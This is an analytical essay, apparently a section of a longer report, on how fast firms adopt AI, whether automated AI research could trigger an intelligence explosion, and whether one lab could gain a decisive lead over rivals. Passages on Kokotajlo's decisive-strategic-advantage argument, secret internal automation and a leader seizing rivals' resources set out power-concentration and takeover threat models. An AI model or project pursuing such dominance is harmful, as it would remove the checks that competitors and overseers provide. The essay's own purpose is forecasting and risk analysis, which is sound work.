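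The electric motor was an easy replacement for the steam engine too, and it did little for productivity until factories were reorganized around it. But fuel made up at most about 3% of a manufacturer's costs, while workers receive about half of the world's income. If AI took over a tenth of all work at negligible cost, firms would save around 5% of what they spend, on average, before reorganizing anything. They would have a much stronger reason to start using AI than factory owners had to start using electric motors in 1890.

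AI could also speed up the reorganization. Suppose a firm takes 24 months to change its software and routines, with 18 months spent on skilled work and six on waiting for approvals. If AI systems do the work ten times as fast, the change takes just under eight months. Even faster AI could not bring it below six months, because the wait for approvals stays the same. A software company that needs few approvals would gain far more than a hospital.

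Reorganization is unnecessary if AI replaces the whole firm. A new company can have AI systems do its accounting, customer service and programming from the start, so it has no old routines to change. Its customers may notice only that the service is cheaper.

How much of this happens depends on whether AI can do whole jobs or just many of the tasks within them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Railways similarly replaced horses on long journeys but brought more goods to stations, which created more work for horses over the last few miles, and their numbers grew. Trucks later took over that work too. An occupation can therefore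 grow while machines take over parts of it, but that growth is little evidence of what will happen when they can do the rest.

### Whether competition speeds adoption

A manager who would rather delay adopting AI may have to adopt it anyway if rivals start charging much less. How soon the manager has to act depends on what the firm has already paid for.

Suppose a factory sells its product for \$100, of which \$80 pays running costs such as wages, fuel and materials, and \$20 covers the plant. A new type of plant costs the same but cuts running costs to \$65. The owner of a working factory would have to spend \$20 to save \$15, so the old plant stays. A new firm, which has to build a plant anyway, can charge as little as \$85. The old factory still covers its running costs at that price, so it can stay open until the plant wears out. Serviceable old factories could therefore hold back electrification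 even in a competitive market.

An office-based business is much more exposed to cheaper competitors. If \$95 of every \$100 it earns goes on wages and other running costs, it would lose money by matching a new firm that offers the same service for \$85. It has to change, find customers who will pay more, or close. AI costs could fall steadily for years without affecting such businesses much, then threaten most of them at about the same time, when new firms' prices drop below their running costs.

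New firms would still need time to grow, which can be estimated with the same formula as for a project outgrowing the world. If new firms start with 1% of a market, they reach half of it once they have doubled 6.6 times relative to the old ones. That takes under seven years if each doubling takes a year, and about 20 months if each takes three months. Thousands of small firms could share this growth, so competition could cause an abrupt change without giving any one of them a dominant share.

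Competition can also discourage adoption. In some models that Fink and colleagues review, each additional adopter gains less because rivals already have the technology. In others, moving early brings an advantage, so firms have a reason to hurry. Laws can protect established firms too. *Lab vs. Life* compares AI startups with Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, but a company that ignored the rules on medicines or aircraft would find it much harder to stay in business.

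There is little evidence yet that AI-based firms are displacing others. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that younger and more productive firms use AI more. This fits the argument, but productive firms may adopt most technologies sooner. Large firms, which newcomers would have to undercut, also use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from Census Bureau data that 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50.

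### What firms and workers reported in 2026

Surveys in 2026 gave very different figures for AI use because they asked different questions. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bureau's latest result. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives whether their firms actively use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, apparently using data from the corporate-card company Ramp.

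| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI for anything in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| St. Louis Fed | Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% |

The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a partly machine-written summary of a Census paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026 and that those firms employed 32% of workers. A firm also counts as a user whether one person drafted an advertisement with a chatbot or AI answered every customer. In the four-country survey, executives who say they use AI regularly use it for an average of only about an hour and a half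 a week.

The Census trend is also less steep than it looks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Roughly 8 of the 21 percentage points gained since 2023 therefore came from the new question. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. This may affect the answers, but nobody knows how yet.

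Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI, almost the same share, 94.6%, reported no change. If a firm only hires fewer beginners, its workforce may not shrink for years, so the survey could fail to detect an early effect. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs estimates 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data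 centers.

Firms may be postponing job cuts. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). Goldman expects a job market with little hiring and little firing to last another year, while skeptics think managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, a recession could bring several years' worth of automation layoffs at once. Unemployment would rise abruptly, but total output would be falling, so this would not be the start of an economic explosion.

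### What these figures can show about a later threshold

The 2026 figures mostly describe AI that helps people work. According to The Culled Criterion's summary, two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly use it to support workers' tasks, and only 2% report cutting jobs because of it. The estimate that using AI in 0.5–3.5% of working hours raised labor productivity by 0.125–0.875% implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. If people used equally helpful AI in every working hour, output would rise by 25%. That would add about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth if spread over twenty years, or about 4.6 points if spread over five. Wider use of today's kind of AI assistance could therefore raise growth noticeably for a few years, but could not keep it high.

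An abrupt and lasting transition would need AI that helps workers much more than it does now or replaces them altogether. The figures can't show when such AI will arrive or how fast firms would adopt it, because a firm that takes years to retrain its staff around a tool might need only months to replace them. But the figures are evidence against the idea that firms already have excellent replacements for most workers and use them as soon as they can.

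The share of firms using AI will become less informative as it approaches 100%. Better evidence of an abrupt transition would be an occupation losing half its jobs within two or three years of AI learning to do the work, without a fall in output.

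## Whether automated AI research helps one lab or everyone

AI companies can put AI to work faster than most firms because their work is mostly digital, they already have the expertise, and a computer can check many of the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development while people gave it only broad oversight, and by August that share had reached 26%.

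Automated AI research improves the AI that does the research, and Yudkowsky expected this feedback to end in foom. The strength of the feedback determines how fast AI improves, but whether one lab pulls away depends on who benefits. Hanson's objection holds if each improvement helps outsiders nearly as much as the lab that made it.

### The loop and its condition

A lab starts by using AI systems as researchers to find better training methods, write better practice tasks, or make models cheaper to run. It then uses these improvements to build a more capable model or to run more copies of the old one. Either way, it has more research labor to look for the next improvement. Better chips could drive a similar loop, but they take years to design and manufacture, whereas a lab can start using a better model almost immediately.

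The new workforce could be far larger than the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

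More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest ideas go first. Economists usually write this as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the quality of the software, $R$ is research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and better software increases research effort in proportion, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates if

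$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If $r$ is above 1, each round of research adds more labor than the next round needs to keep up the pace, but if it is below 1, progress slows even with AI doing all the work.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of $r$ from three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

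The evidence for these values is thin. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for $r$ extends well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to the equation itself, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor no matter how many there already are. Twenty million researchers can help only if somebody can divide the work into that many useful pieces and combine the results. The article still concludes that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, though possibly after a substantial delay.

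Each trip around the loop also takes time, and training a leading model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of one trip the *generation time*. In many models of the loop, $A$ reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, no matter how much each trip adds. Progress can still be extremely fast. If four successive three-month trips make the software 2, 4, 16 and then 256 times better, it improves more than 30,000-fold in a year.

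### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the other 10% for the final training of its models.

To see how this changes the condition, suppose that research effort combines AI labor $X$ with computing power for experiments $Q$:

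$$R = X^{a}\,Q^{1-a}$$

If labor grows with software quality but the lab has a fixed number of chips for experiments, progress accelerates only if $a\,r$ is above 1. With the average values above, $r$ is about 1.39, so labor's weight $a$ has to be at least 0.72. Even this formula assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is one half and the lab starts with equal amounts of two equally important inputs, an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double its research effort, and the feedback loop soon dies out.

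Better software can relax this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs, if labs can keep learning from small experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They find mixed evidence on whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, but small tests can mislead. For example, the transformer brings large gains in big training runs but only modest ones in small runs, so anyone who had tested it only at small scale would have underrated it.

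A lab can also get more from its chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in 20 AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use one high-end Nvidia chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

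Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost \$282, including the chip, and an attempt by a human expert cost \$9,123.

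This is good evidence that AI can ease the shortage of chips for experiments, but it covers a favorable kind of research, in which every problem had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had not faced the harder version.

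The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, also doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models were quickly getting faster at reaching a good result, but their final results were improving more steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no truly new components. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the problems seem to have rewarded skillful use of known methods.

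TasteVal also supplies the problem, whereas a research lab has to decide which problems are worth solving. Anthropic ran a test closer to that decision, asking which of two AI safety research proposals was better for each of 92 pairs. Human researchers agreed with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

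### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three links:

- *From research to efficiency.* Research effort and the efficiency of training have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage rise in effort brings about the same percentage rise in efficiency. This link has a strength of 1.
- *From efficiency to capability.* Tripling the efficiency of training adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index.
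- *From capability back to research.* Nobody has measured this link well.

The loop sustains itself only if those seven points are enough to triple research effort again, which means each point has to raise effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but even 9% is below the 15% needed. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

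That conclusion depends heavily on how fast training has become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. If research effort still tripled, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so an effect of 9% would be enough. If AI had only doubled engineers' productivity, the effect would be about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

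Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks separately whether AI is taking over research tasks quickly enough and whether it is getting cheaper to run quickly enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks left to humans become weak links and hold research back. If AI only takes over more tasks, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work, so it gains no extra labor. The two conditions are

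$$r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1, \qquad r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1$$

Here $g_\alpha$ is how fast the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks, $g_\nu$ is how fast AI's output per unit of computing grows on tasks it can already do, and $g_R$ is how fast research effort grows. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, $\sigma$, to 0.61.

AI seems to be taking over tasks more than fast enough, with $r_C$ at 3.45. This figure is based on growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and calculates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But the calculation assumes that research has the same mix of short and long tasks as a set of 96 test tasks, which is doubtful for projects that take months.

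Efficiency is much closer to its threshold. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research effort at 0.86, which makes $r_E$ 1.07. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time, and only the efficiency condition fails 37% of the time. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the need for computing to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. It also leaves out much of the benefit of AI that chooses research directions better than any human.

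*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to the rest of the economy. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

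In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which no lab has achieved, so its result is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak today.

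### What a lab can keep to itself

A loop strong enough to accelerate could belong to one lab or to the whole industry. Suppose that a leading lab's own research improves its software at a rate $p_1$ and a rival's improves the rival's software at a rate $p_2$. Each keeps a share of its improvements private, $k_1$ for the leader and $k_2$ for the rival, and the rest reaches the other lab. The leader then gains on the rival at the rate

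$$k_1\,p_1 - k_2\,p_2$$

Improvements that both labs share don't change the gap between them. For example, suppose the leader's research contributes four doublings of software quality a year and the rival's contributes two.

| What leaks | Leader's doublings a year | Rival's doublings a year | Doublings the leader gains on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% of both labs' improvements | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
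| Everything | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All of the rival's improvements, none of the leader's | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Leaks speed up both labs and narrow the gap between them, as Hanson expects. With 80% leaking, the leader would need 25 years to gain the ten doublings that a project with a thousandth of the world's capacity needs, even if better software raised its total capacity in proportion. The most dangerous case is a secretive leader that can still read everyone else's papers.

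The example assumes that the labs find different improvements and that leaks are immediate. If the labs keep finding the same improvements, the leader gains less from secrecy. Ord points out that self-improvement widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. A paper that comes out after the leader has completed several more rounds of self-improvement does little to help the rival catch up.

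A lab's newest models are the easiest thing for it to keep private. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new AI systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Customers may eventually get the same models, but by then the lab has had months of work from them.

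Methods have become more private too. In 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic rules for how language models improve with size and data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the corresponding rules for reinforcement learning remain mostly unpublished, and outsiders know little about how much computing went into training models since 2024. Labs also have private records of their experiments, including failed ones, so a rival may have to use its own chips to test an idea that has already failed elsewhere.

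Even so, many secrets don't last. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model and published its method. Rivals know where to look once they know that something works, and they can also train their own models on a released model's answers. People also carry ideas between companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

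When a lab sells access to a model that can do AI research, other labs can use that skill too. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't need to work at Anthropic to use Opus 5.5, and a competitor could likewise pay for a model that chooses experiments well. Hanson's argument that innovators sell access to their work applies here, because labs need the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a firm's sales can pay for more chips and data, which lead to better models and more sales. A lab that keeps its best model to itself loses some of that revenue. But chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time, so the more a lab's models speed up its research, the more progress it gives up by selling access.

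Automation could also reduce how much knowledge leaks out of a lab. Researchers who change jobs take less knowledge with them if AI systems did most of the work and few people understand it. Human researchers often want to publish to advance their careers, and that pressure weakens as they do less of the research. But rivals with similar AI researchers may soon make the same discoveries independently. It is unclear which effect will be stronger.

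Rivals can't copy chips as they can methods, so even if every method were public, a lab with twice as many chips could still run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. In the formula, this makes $p_1$ larger than $p_2$, but the leader gains only to the extent that it can keep the resulting improvements private. More chips would also let it run more copies of the finished model, an advantage that lasts but doesn't grow by itself.

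### A faster laboratory and a faster economy

AI research could speed up without much effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Automated AI research needs only the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, mostly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

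A narrow acceleration may also be short, because the steps of training that AI can't speed up come to limit the overall pace. Other steps may have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt, which could look like the start of an explosion until the easy improvements ran out.

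An acceleration that reaches the wider economy needs more than software. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, research in other fields and the extra output that pays for it also strengthen the acceleration. This would involve chipmakers, power companies and customers, most of whom deal with several competing labs. A chipmaker that used AI to design a better chip would normally want to sell it to every lab. The more the acceleration depends on such firms, the harder it is for one lab to keep the gains.

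Hanson's objection is therefore weakest while the acceleration stays inside a lab. The software loop is the fastest, and the lab can run it with little from outsiders beyond the chips and electricity it already has. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

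## Whether competition prevents a concentrated lead when growth is fast

A small lead stays small if rivals can catch up quickly. Hanson expects them to, because leaders sell what they make, rivals learn from it, and customers can buy from someone else. All of this happens in today's AI industry.

Rivals can copy a system even when its developer explains little about it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a model that is on sale, which developers loosely call *distillation*. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation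 could let a follower get close to the best models with several times less computing power.

Customers can also switch to a cheaper model. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its new model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's model scored 55 on one widely used index, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading American models. Anthropic can't charge much more than Moonshot for work that both models do well. But according to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, many users still pay for the most capable model because the best models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

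Competition of this kind limits how long a lead lasts, but the value of the lead during that time depends on how fast everyone is growing.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A follower's *lag* is the calendar time it needs to reach the leader's present level. If both follow the same path, with a lag $L$ and a doubling time $T$, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag |
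|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

In an ordinary industry, rivals who stay within three months of the leader are practically level with it. If the doubling time falls to a month, a three-month lag leaves the leader with eight times as much as the follower. This is the most serious problem for Hanson's view, because it arises even if competition is as strong as before.

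A project eight times as large as any one rival can still be much smaller than all its rivals combined. If it has twenty rivals of equal size, it has less than 30% of the total. If a project with a thousandth of the world's capacity started doubling every month, and everyone else started doing the same three months later, the project would end up with about 0.8% of the total. It would need a ten-month head start to match the rest of the world.

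The advantage is also temporary. If the leader reaches a physical limit and stops growing, the follower catches up three months later. An eightfold lead becomes lasting dominance only if the leader uses it before then, for example to take over its rivals' resources or stop them from developing their systems further.

### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known argument that widely shared progress could still produce a concentrated lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted Christiano's expectation that the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

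Kokotajlo drew his evidence from the history of war. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

He also had an answer to Hanson's question of how a small project could out-innovate everyone else combined. In his model, a project can use its own secret discoveries as well as everything that others make public. The project with the most secrets therefore has more to work with than any rival, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

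Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also did not think a leading project would have to sell its discoveries. DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, and he thought a project could run on money from investors or a parent company for about five years.

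Commenters on the essay pointed out that the claim about money is hard to accept in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every three months, a project with a fixed budget has only one-sixteenth of its original share of world spending after a year. Rivals who sell their work and reinvest the income soon have far more computers. One commenter suggested that a project could sell services without revealing its methods, as Google does with search, and AI companies do this today. Kokotajlo suggested a government project, whose budget could keep up with growth because a government can tax the whole economy.

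### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival learns 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind, but if research speeds up tenfold and it learns 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months behind.

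He compares two labs that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the labs get 90% of their progress from public discoveries, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time becomes much smaller.

The lag therefore stays fixed when labs rely on their own secrets and shrinks when they rely on public knowledge. To calculate how much it shrinks, suppose that each lab finds ideas faster the more ideas it has, and that a share $p$ of its progress comes from private work. When everyone's research speeds up by a factor $s$, the leader's advantage in ideas grows by $s^{p}$. The follower's pace grows by $s$, so the lag becomes

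$$L_{\text{new}} = \frac{L_{\text{old}}}{s^{\,1-p}}$$

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If AI systems improved at the same rate, a three-month lag would put a developer behind by a factor of 1.35. The table gives the results if progress then became seven times as fast, cutting the doubling time to one month.

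| Share of each lab's progress from private work | Lag after the speedup | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 months | 8 times |
| Half | 5 weeks | 2.2 times |
| A tenth | 16 days | 1.43 times |
| None | 13 days | 1.35 times |

If nearly all progress is public, Hanson is right that faster growth barely changes the leader's advantage. But a follower would then have to learn about an improvement, build it into a new system and start using it within about two weeks. Some of these steps may not speed up. A training run might take months, and a data center needs time to install new chips. If one month of the original three-month lag can't be shortened, the leader ends up 2.4 times ahead even when every discovery is public.

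The calculation treats the labs alike, but one lab could keep its work secret while others publish theirs. Kokotajlo's review suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. To get far ahead this way, a company has to do a large share of the research, but not more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world's improvements add up to ten doublings, the company makes three of them in secret, and nobody else rediscovers them. The company is then eight times ahead of a rival that has all the public improvements. If it makes only 1% of the improvements, it is 7% ahead.

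### How far behind followers were in 2026

The best data on lags come from *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On December 3, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

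Other tests give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, both compare scores on cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests of various abilities. Some of them have questions that are not public, which matters because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones.

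| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

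Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the cybersecurity estimate is less precise than it looks.

The difference between three months and ten matters little to most customers today. But an economy that doubled every month would grow by a factor of 8 in three months and by a factor of about 1,000 in ten.

These lags have not clearly shrunk as AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed to 4–7 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months around December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest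 gap in January 2025, a month after that peak. The pace of progress had almost doubled by late 2025, so the lags would have roughly halved if they shrank in proportion. The general lag seems closer to staying fixed than to shrinking in proportion, though the estimates are too noisy to settle it.

Even a four-month lag already gives the leader some advantage. Epoch AI equates that lag to eight points on its capability index, which by Cunningham and colleagues' figures is roughly equivalent to making training 3.5 times as efficient.

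Raschka's method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Strictly, a lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and the two figures are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider than the public one, or narrower if followers hold back their models for longer.

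The leader's closest competitors are other companies with closed models. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, three points behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. A Google model released in early September had scored only 157. Anthropic then moved ahead again in November. Somebody would still be ahead when growth sped up, but the lead changes so often that today's gaps are little help in predicting who.

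### Holding back the best model

Competition is less effective at preventing a concentrated lead when a company doesn't sell its best system. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations to help them secure their own software, because it was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

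By June, Uren (2026) had prematurely argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made such restrictions pointless. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, below Mythos Preview's 165.

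Open-weight models caught up with a related system soon afterward. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, performed about equally well on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro starting in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. The restrictions on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders some time, but could not keep that level of ability scarce for long.

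Anthropic kept the new class of model from general customers for only about two months. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This fits Hanson's expectation that innovators sell access to what they make. But if AI systems doubled in ability every month, two months of exclusive use would give a fourfold lead, and five months a 32-fold lead.

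Restricting access to a model can also slow followers down. Epoch AI points out that rivals can't easily distill a model if its developer keeps it private or offers it only to chosen customers. Followers could therefore fall further behind when companies decide that their models are too powerful to sell.

### Firms, countries and continents

During the Industrial Revolution, competition did more to limit the lead of individual firms than the lead of countries. No factory owner came to rule a country. Within Britain, a rival firm could hire away skilled workers, buy the same machines and borrow from the same banks. But some countries became much richer and stronger than others, and European countries together took control of much of the world.

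Britain tried to keep its lead by passing laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but according to Kokotajlo, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks an AI project could keep secrets better because it is much smaller than an economy and would have to keep them for only a few years. The technology that leaked from Britain mostly went to countries that could use it, so there were always several great powers to keep each other in check. The leaks did much less to protect countries that lacked the capital, skills or political independence to industrialize.

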